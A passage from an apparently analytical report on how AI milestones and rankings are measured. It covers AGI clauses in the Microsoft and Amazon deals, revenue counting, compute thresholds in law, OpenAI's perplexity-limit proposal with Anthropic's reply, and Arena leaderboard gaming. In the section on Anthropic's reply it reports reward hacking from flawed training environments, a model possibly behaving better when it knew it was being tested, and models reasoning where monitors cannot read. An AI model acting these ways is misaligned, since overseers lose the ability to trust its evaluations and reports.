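The end of 2030 is a much clearer endpoint than a finding about AGI, and no such finding can bring the date forward. In the manipulation condition, Δp is now zero for anyone who might have wanted to influence that finding. OpenAI gave up the chance to stop paying early in exchange for a cap on what it can owe, and Microsoft no longer has to worry about a sudden declaration of AGI.

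The companies also gave up the purpose of the original clause. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft can use it commercially for another four years, which OpenAI had insisted on preventing in 2019. If AGI arrives in 2033, Microsoft's licence will already have expired, although it would still have been in force under the 2019 terms. A fixed date therefore leaves OpenAI with the risk of fast progress and Microsoft with the risk of slow progress, and they have to account for both risks in advance. That suits two companies dividing revenue, but it would suit a safety commitment much less well, because a promise to take precautions from 2030 doesn't help if the dangerous model appears in 2028.

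### Amazon's unnamed milestones

A newer deal may have had a similar trigger. The Information reported on 25 February 2026 that part of a planned Amazon investment could depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon's $50 Billion OpenAI Investment Could Hinge on AGI*. Two days later, Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) disclosed a commitment to buy $35 billion of OpenAI shares, on top of $15 billion due in March. Amazon could buy the $35 billion of shares at any time, but had to buy them all if OpenAI listed its shares in the United States or met "specified milestones". The commitment would lapse at the end of 2028.

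Amazon left the definition of the milestones out of the public copy of the agreement. Asked about the AGI theory on television, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", GeekWire reports. His answer doesn't rule out a deal that pays $35 billion when OpenAI reaches AGI, because such a deal wouldn't stop at that point. OpenAI would have gained from a decision that the milestones had been met, and the public could not see what the test was or who would apply it.

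The question no longer matters for that money, because Amazon has paid all of it. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports from a July filing that Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June. Drecksler (2026), in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*, points out that the filing does not identify which milestones, if any, released the money. OpenAI had not listed its shares. According to GeekWire, reaching the milestone would have obliged Amazon to buy everything that remained within five business days, so two payments in different quarters look more like voluntary purchases, though reaching the milestone in the last days of June could also explain them. Neither Amazon's investment nor Microsoft's revenue share now has a known payment that depends on AGI.

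### What counts as revenue

Microsoft's revenue share still depends on a figure that OpenAI calculates, and revenue can be counted in more than one way. In September 2026, Axios and other news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. On 8 October, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put it at $50 billion. The figures differ because the higher one counted sales through partners in full, not because OpenAI's sales had collapsed. The higher figure came from information that OpenAI had shared with investors who wanted to compare the company with Anthropic.

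Anthropic and OpenAI normally account for sales through cloud companies differently. If a cloud company sells $100 of Anthropic's AI, Anthropic books the whole $100 as revenue and treats the cloud company's share as a cost, which is called gross counting. For certain partner sales, OpenAI uses net counting, which records only the part it keeps. The choice depends on which firm is the "principal", meaning the one that controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, and the accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions (*Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026).

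Annualised revenue also depends on which month is chosen. Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati, in *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023*, define it as the past month's revenue multiplied by 12. A one-off sale of $100 million in the chosen month therefore adds $1.2 billion to the annual figure.

Suppose a forecasting question is about whether a company's annualised revenue will exceed $60 billion. In the month used for the calculation, the company sells $3.5 billion directly. Customers pay another $2 billion through partners, and the company keeps 30% of that. The figures are invented.

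| | Net counting | Gross counting |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sales | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Sales through partners | $0.6 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Revenue for the month | $4.1 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Multiplied by 12 | $49.2 billion | $66.0 billion |
| Above $60 billion? | No | Yes |

A forecaster who gave this an 80% chance gets a Brier score of 0.04 under gross counting and 0.64 under net counting, even though the customers, prices and products are the same.

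The choice between gross and net counting could similarly reverse a real comparison. In early September, Axios put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion, counted gross. A source familiar with the company's finances estimated that net counting would lower this by 6% to 10%, to between about $58 billion and $61 billion. OpenAI's figures for the end of September were $70 billion gross and $50 billion net, so OpenAI is ahead if both companies count gross and Anthropic is ahead if both count net. Anthropic may have grown between the two dates, so these figures don't establish which company was larger. But a bet on the leader would have had to specify gross or net counting, because requiring the same method for both companies would not have been enough to settle it.

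Counting revenue as net instead of gross lowers OpenAI's figure by about 29%, compared with 6% to 10% for Anthropic. OpenAI may sell more through partners, or its partners may keep a larger share of each sale. OpenAI's gross figure may also include kinds of partnership that Anthropic's does not. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* cites a source who told the broadcaster CNBC that the gross figure included gross revenue from partnerships with companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia.

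The higher figure was useful to OpenAI, whether or not anyone lied, because the company was negotiating to raise money at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. That valuation is 20 times annualised revenue if revenue is $70 billion, and 28 times if it is $50 billion. A question that closed on 30 September and relied on press reports would have resolved on the higher figure, and its criteria would have had to state whether the October correction could reopen it. Using audited revenue for a full financial year avoids most of these problems, but it still requires a choice between gross and net revenue, and the audited figure is available only months after the year ends.

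## Legal and proposed limits measured by the regulated company: training compute and perplexity

Lawmakers use *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which AI models fall under their strictest rules. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Under all three laws, the company does the counting, and its engineers have some choice in how to count. In November 2026 OpenAI suggested limiting a different quantity, perplexity, which companies also currently measure themselves.

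### Who counts the operations

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", a classification that requires the company to test the model, secure it and report serious incidents. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects companies to estimate training compute before the main training run begins, so a company can end up giving notice months before the model exists.

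The guidelines accept two ways of estimating. A company can multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reached in practice. Or it can work from the model's design, using a standard approximation for language models:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the number of operations used in training, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The 6 is there because training takes about two operations per parameter to predict each token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore reaches 10²⁵ operations after 10²⁵ / (6 × 10¹¹) tokens, or about 16.7 trillion, and the American threshold of 10²⁶ after about 167 trillion. For models that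 use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the parameters in use.

The guidelines tolerate an error of 30%. A company that reported 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith might have used 11.7 × 10²⁴, which is above the threshold.

If the Commission doubts a figure, it can demand documents, such as records of chip use, and it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information. These powers took effect in August 2026. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also classify a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users, so a company gains less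 by bringing its total just under that threshold.

California's SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but it doesn't require the company to file the total with the state. An attorney general who suspected an undercount would have to obtain the records through an investigation or a lawsuit.

### One model on both sides of the line

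Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training takes 9.0 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the European line. The table adds other work that might have gone into the same model. All the figures are invented. The "teacher" is a model with 500 billion parameters. A model uses about 2ND operations to read or write text, because it makes predictions without adjusting its parameters.

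| Added to the main run | Extra operations | Total | Over 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Reinforcement learning on 1.5 trillion tokens of the model's own attempts | 0.9 × 10²⁴ | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| The same, including the work of writing those attempts | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 10.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Having the teacher write 1.2 trillion of the training tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 10.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
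| Distillation, with the teacher's predictions on 2 trillion tokens as the target | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 11.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Merging with a second model that took 6 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 15.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes |

The AI Act's preamble settles some of these cases by including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total, along with the main run. The Act also refers to "cumulative" computation, which favours adding together the compute used to train the two merged models, although merging them (averaging their parameters) takes almost none. SB 53 names reinforcement learning but not synthetic data, so a company in California could argue for excluding the compute a teacher model uses to generate training text.

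Distillation is the hardest case. If a teacher model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and those operations count towards each student model's total, every student exceeds the European threshold, however small it is. If they don't count, a student can acquire much of the teacher's ability from computation left out of its own total.

### Estimates from outside

Epoch AI keeps a public database of training compute. Where a company has disclosed the number of parameters and tokens, its researchers can use 6ND. Otherwise they use reports about hardware. Ten thousand chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 30 days at 40% of that speed, perform about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations. At 30% they perform 0.78 × 10²⁵. A company's engineers know which percentage is right, but outsiders usually have to guess it, along with the number of chips and days. When a company has disclosed almost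 nothing, Epoch AI uses clues such as the model's benchmark results. Even the estimates it labels "confident" may be wrong by a factor of about three, and its speculative ones by a factor of about 30. These estimates can distinguish a 10²⁴ model from a 10²⁶ one, but they can't settle a dispute about a model near the threshold.

A disclosure by Anthropic in December 2026 showed that informed estimates of training compute can be far off. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish put most of the Claude models released that year below 10²⁶ operations, many of them far below, including some that had advanced the frontier. The totals include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on LessWrong. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates such figures as an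 outsider, cut his earlier guess of 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 models by a factor of about four. That reduction would be explained if Anthropic had used half as many chips as he assumed and trained at 16-bit precision instead of 8-bit, which roughly halves the operations each chip does per second.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so Anthropic may not have had to publish one for some of its leading models. McCandlish didn't say which ones. Nesov thinks the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more, and a single model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under the law. But the threshold is quickly becoming outdated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), a study that Google DeepMind funded and took part in, estimates that the compute needed for a given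 level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations this year could take 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after, which is below even the European threshold.

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a company might soon be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶. Anthropic has asked since June for the American threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵. Kaplan's claim is easier to believe because it supports a rule that would cover more of Anthropic's own models, but nobody outside the company can check it.

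### Perplexity as a limit

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on capability limits and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. The suggested measure, perplexity, came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he had argued for using it to compare developers and inform shared safety standards, and had published OpenAI's own figures as a first step.

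Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after *pretraining*, the long first stage in which it learns from a large body of text. At each point in a test text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on that token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, in units called nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of one half gives 0.69. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over all T tokens:

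$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\ln p_t\right)$$

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average loss. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and an unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

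That range may be close. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.732 to 0.70 would take two and a half months at the newer pace and almost a year and a half at the older one.

Perplexity depends on the model's *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a document is 2,000 nats. If the tokenizer splits the document into 1,000 tokens, the average loss per token is 2 nats and the perplexity is e² ≈ 7.4. If it produces 800 longer tokens, the average is 2.5 nats and the perplexity is 12.2, although the model has predicted the document equally well. The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the document's length in bytes instead. If the document takes up 4,000 bytes,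 the result is 0.5 nats per byte in both cases.

Without some such correction, a shared limit of 0.70 on the companies' raw losses would have banned every Claude model. Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1, released in March 2023, to 0.225 for an unreleased model of November 2026. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits words into many more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its figures. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this was easy and that they had not yet proposed a specific rule. OpenAI's own series may also need the adjustment, since the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the concern that the published curve may not correct for this change.

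Measuring perplexity per byte doesn't make companies' scores comparable if they test on different texts. A repetitive file full of standard phrases is easier to predict than a dense one. OpenAI uses a fixed sample of its internal code that it keeps out of training, and Anthropic uses its own code. OpenAI keeps its sample secret so that no model can learn it in advance, but this prevents outsiders from judging whether the sample is fair. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small.

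The philosopher Toby Ord questioned the use of code, since recent models train on more of it and might improve faster on it than on other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the perplexity of 19 models that anyone can download on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of results correlated strongly, so a test on code is probably adequate, though this doesn't show that OpenAI's particular sample is.

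### What a loss limit could do well

Loss has advantages over the compute thresholds already in law. It reflects better algorithms and data as well as more chips, so a company can't get under the limit just by training more efficiently. Unlike a benchmark, it has no maximum score, although some text is inherently unpredictable and nobody knows how low the loss can go. A company can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage where a model learns from rewards and may develop dangerous behaviors. That could give warning of abilities that nobody has yet written a test for.

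In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support even a simple limit, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates it. They prefer a concrete number to a company's promise to write a convincing argument that its model is safe. They think that auditors would notice the worst manipulation and that the companies could improve the standard over time. But they worry that researchers would keep discovering better training methods during a pause without using them, so a company that later broke the agreement could catch up very quickly.

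Ivanov found that among models with equal perplexity, scores on a general capability index still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the pattern holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov does not assume, capping perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

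### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan's post of 4 December praised Pachocki for sharing the data and published Anthropic's own curve in return. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool. As the basis for a limit, however, it misses what reinforcement learning adds. The post compares OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that grew out of the work by Ho and colleagues. Their method estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and fits all the results together to give each model a single capability number. 机器之心 gives these figures from the post:

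| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Loss also failed to track capability in Anthropic's data, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. The index is one company's private scoring of its rival, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but Ivanov's results on public models support the same conclusion. The figures are decisive only against a limit that uses loss alone, whereas Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining among the difficulties and wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

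Kaplan also argues that companies could easily make their measured pretraining loss look worse, an instance of Goodhart's law. A developer might change how it winds down training, or train the model partly for a goal other than predicting the next token. Either change would raise the loss but leave the finished product about as good. Customers don't pay for pretraining loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing, whereas it could lower a capability score only by making its product worse or lying.

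Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns that letter a probability of zero, so the first Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, though it could still be extremely capable. A developer could evade a limit with a much smaller change. If a model shifts 2% of its probability at every step to a token that never appears, its average loss rises by −ln 0.98, or about 0.02. That would move it from 0.69, below a limit of 0.70, to 0.71, and a little further training would undo the change. With the cost of manipulation (C) close to zero, deterrence depends on the chance of detection and the penalty, and the proposal doesn't yet specify either. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to see whether hidden ability comes back. They also concede that when a company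 adopts a new training method, it may be unclear whether the company is gaming the measure.

The last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also compared four Claude models that went through the later training stages together. An automated audit gave the smallest, Haiku 5.5, a misalignment score of 3.19. The larger models did better, with 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

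This is the weakest part of the reply. The evidence comes from only four models, all from one company, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaved better under observation. Stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because models with lower loss can do more of their thinking without writing it down where monitors could read it. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

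Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and also track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This doesn't seem self-serving, because a shared ceiling on Anthropic's own index would probably stop Anthropic first. Its best unreleased model scored 186.3 on that index in November, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. The comparison is rough because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal set-up and the OpenAI models in their public ones.

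### Who would hold the text and see the model

The Rupture Brief notes that neither the Altman and Brockman essay nor Pachocki's names an outside verifier. Each company could keep testing on its own code, but then the limits would not be comparable and each company would vouch for its own compliance. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

If the third party sends the test text to the companies, they can train on it, which makes it useless for testing the next model. If a company sends its unreleased model to the third party, somebody may steal it. An independent evaluator could instead bring the text into the company and run the test there, on a machine that the company's researchers can't read from. Another option is to use text newer than the model's training data, as Ivanov did, so that the model can't have memorised it. The verifier then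 wouldn't have to keep one sample secret for years. But some passages are harder to predict than others, so the verifier would also have to run a fixed reference model on each new text and adjust the limit accordingly.

Outside evaluators may soon work inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed people from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. These evaluators would still need the right to publish what they find. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish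 its highest-level conclusions.

An agreement could have the evaluator publish only whether a model is above or below the limit, which would tell competitors much less than the full curve. The evaluator would also need access to each model during pretraining, because a company that learns of a breach only at release will already have trained the model past the limit and may have used it internally for months.

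## Arena: a model ranking whose customers are the companies it ranks

AI companies measure their own danger levels and compute totals. Arena's best-known ranking, by contrast, comes from public votes, and no AI developer owns Arena. Its weakness is that it earns its money by testing models for the companies it ranks. Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in 2025. Developers quote its scores when they launch models, and people bet on which company will rank first.

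### How votes become a score

A visitor types a prompt and gets two answers from models whose names are hidden. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Publishing each model's share of wins would flatter models that mostly met weak opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sports rankings. Each model has a rating R, and the chance that A beats B in a decided vote is

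$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The predicted result depends only on the difference between the ratings. If A leads by 100 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25) ≈ 0.56, and A should win 1/1.56, or about 64%, of decided votes. If A leads by 10 points, it should win 51.4%. Arena's software looks for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable.

The method can rank models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A is 200 points above C and should beat it 76% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed outside study of Arena, sets out the assumptions this requires. Strength has to carry over from one pairing to the next, a chain of match-ups has to link any two models, and the votes on each model have to be an unbiased sample of how it performs.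 Most of the dispute about Arena concerns the last assumption.

Voters also respond to presentation. Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do better. In August 2024 Arena introduced *style control*, which adds terms to the formula to account for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. The software estimates each feature's effect from the votes and removes it from the ratings.

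In an invented example, model X beats model Y in 55% of decided votes, which gives it a 35-point lead, but X usually writes longer answers. If the extra length is worth 50 points, as estimated from all the votes, X trails Y by 15 points once style control is applied. When Arena first applied the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Style control can also overcorrect, because some answers are longer because they contain more of what the user needs. Arena made the adjusted ranking the default in 2025, so a claim about "the top model on Arena" from before then may resolve differently under the current default.

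Arena has since added more rankings, including one in July 2026 that takes factual accuracy into account as well as voters' preferences. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which scores agents on several signals, put Claude Fable 5.2 first on 22 November with 1,487 points, more than 100 ahead of the next model. On task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led by 1,346 to 1,338. The choice of measure would have changed the result of a bet on the leading model, but not of a bet on the leading company.

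### What the 2025 audit found

Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million votes from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also sampled live match-ups from January to March 2025, which let them identify many of the models that companies were testing under code names.

Meta had 27 such private variants on the main ranking shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the ranking for models that handle images. Google had ten, the small developer Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. A company could test many variants, see their scores and publish only the best, because Arena did not require it to release the others or reveal which models they were. The abstract of the NeurIPS conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta and refers to "one provider".

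Some models also appeared far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from OpenAI and Google took part in up to 34% of all match-ups, compared with 3.3% for Reka's. A developer that runs its own model sees every prompt sent to it, so more appearances give it more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 124 models that anyone can download received a combined 38.6%. They also found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing without notice, although Arena officially listed 47 models as retired.

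To test how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained versions of a model on different data mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. This pattern is what one would expect if the training taught the model what Arena's users ask and like, and it is a fairly clean example of Goodhart's law.

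The lead researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company that was an interested party because its own models were on the ranking. They began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its rivals. Willison calls the paper "quite salty". But the paper also had co-authors at Princeton, Stanford and other institutions, and it discloses Cohere's submissions at length.

### Why the best of ten scores is too high

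A measured score is a model's true strength plus some luck, because a different set of voters would have given a slightly different result. If a developer submits ten identical models, some will score above their true strength by chance. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.56 for two draws and about 2.0 for 27.

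Singh and colleagues simulated how much selecting the best of several variants raises an Arena score, but the first version of their paper gives two incompatible results. The summary of findings says that ten variants add about 100 points, while the main text says that 20 variants add about 50. Dividing each gain by the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws gives the standard deviation it assumes between variants' scores, which is about 65 points for the first and 27 for the second. The simulation correctly shows that selection raises the score, but the size of the rise depends almost entirely on the spread the researchers chose.

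Their live tests are better evidence of the effect's size. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling Arena that the copies were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models ranked between them. They also submitted two different candidates for the final version of the larger Aya Vision 32B. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

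The published margins of error for the identical copies were about 21 points either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11, so a 17-point gap between them is ordinary noise. A developer who tested ten identical copies and published the best score could expect to gain about 17 points by luck. The 38-point gap between the two 32B candidates is harder to explain by luck and probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked them.

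Choosing the highest-scoring of several different variants combines the two effects. Suppose ten variants have true strengths that vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measurement adds an error with a standard deviation of 11 points. The highest measured score will on average be about 35 points above the mean. Roughly 27 of those points are a real advantage with Arena's voters, and 8 are luck that new votes should gradually remove. Whether the 27 points are a fault in the ranking depends on what the reader wants it to measure. A customer choosing a chatbot may be glad that Meta released its most popular version, but a forecaster comparing two companies' research would want to know that one of them had 27 attempts and the other had one.

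### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download, but the version that took second place on Arena was a different, "experimental" one. Arena said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, that Meta should have made clear the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of its match-ups so that people could see what voters had preferred, and added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it came 32nd.

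Arena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and promised to tighten the rules. The experimental model had won real votes, but its result was wrongly attached to the name of another product. A bet on Maverick's rank that closed in the first days of April would have resolved on a model the public could not get, unless the criteria had required the ranked model to be identical to the released one.

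### Arena's reply

The company, then called LMArena, answered the audit in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Its strongest objection is that the simulation's 100-point figure comes from a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily, not from anything that happened on the site. Arena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. A gain of that size is plausible, because a rating based on 3,000 evenly split votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high.

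How quickly the gain disappears is less certain. If a model has 2,000 votes from before its release and Arena pools them with new ones, half of the lucky gain remains after 2,000 new votes and a tenth after 18,000. The remaining gain could decide a claim that resolves in the week of a launch, but it doesn't matter much six months later.

Arena also correctly noted that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the test showed no meaningful difference between them. Singh and colleagues would presumably agree, because they argue that a developer can choose a model based on meaningless differences. When the differences are real, Arena considers it a benefit that testing helps developers find their best model.

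In its response on data, Arena disputed the paper's figure of 8.8% for open-source models, which leaves out downloadable families such as Llama and Gemma. Arena put the full share at 40.9%. The paper counts those families separately, and its figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the total. Arena had a better point about ArenaHard, which has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so a gain of 112% there need not carry over to the live ranking. But in October 2026 Arena reported that training on five million of its votes had lifted one image model to second place on its live image ranking, which makes the general worry about training on Arena data harder to dismiss.

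Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It also said that its policy was not secret, because it had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. But in the same response it promised to "explicitly state" that everyone could test several variants, which suggests that a small developer reading the earlier rules might not have known this. Arena said that it sampled the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that large companies often have several of these models.

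The company said it would state explicitly that developers may test several variants, and would mark retired models clearly. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the company would label the score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. A year later, in its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena went further on some of the audit's recommendations and declined others.

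| Recommendation in the audit | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Only the developer sees the results of private tests, and it can withdraw a model |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No fixed limit, subject to capacity |
| Retire equal shares of closed and downloadable models | No quota |
| Choose match-ups to reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Usually equal chances, with more appearances for new and leading models |
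| List every retired model | Adopted |

Arena now labels a model's score "preliminary" after any anonymous test, however many variants the developer tried. This rule covers more models than the 2025 plan, but the label stays until the model has "enough" new votes, which is vaguer than the plan's threshold of 2,000. The ratings formula also reweights votes, which can remove the direct effect of unequal sampling on scores, but the favoured developers still receive extra prompts.

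Other rules are a response to the Maverick episode. A developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and must make it available within two weeks. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, nobody can stop the test, and Arena will publish the score. Developers can therefore hide a bad result only for unreleased models, where the audit found the problem.

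The rules on which models qualify may change again. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the same policy, admits only "first-party foundation models", which apparently excludes companies that adapt someone else's model. The April version has no such condition.

### Votes cast in bad faith

Singh and colleagues studied companies that follow the rules. Two other studies from 2025 estimated how many dishonest votes it would take to change a model's rank. Min and colleagues (*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*) used about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred new ones could raise a model's rank. Huang and colleagues (*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*) estimated that it would take roughly a thousand, based on an offline simulation.

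The effect shrinks as a model collects more honest votes. An extra 300 wins would add about 32 points to a model with 3,000 evenly split votes, but only about one point to a model with 100,000. New models are the most exposed, and they are also the ones people argue about and bet on.

Arena said it knew of no such attempt on its ranking. Huang and colleagues worked with its developers on defences, including bot protection, limits on how fast anyone can vote, and detection of suspicious users, with logins and further human checks to follow. These raise the cost of an attack (C in the manipulation condition) and the chance of detection (q). The simulations reflect weaker defences, so they probably understate how many votes an attacker would need today.

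### Money from the companies on the list

Arena began selling evaluations in September 2025, and its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. Its annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, and investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October. Arena has run more than 300 tests of unreleased models, according to *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, a note by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

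Arena's founders argue that the business has "structural neutrality". AI companies pay for Arena's evaluations because people trust its public ranking, so selling a place on that ranking would destroy the trust that makes the evaluations worth buying. Sacra makes much the same argument and adds that Arena applies the same method to every public model, whether or not the developer is a customer.

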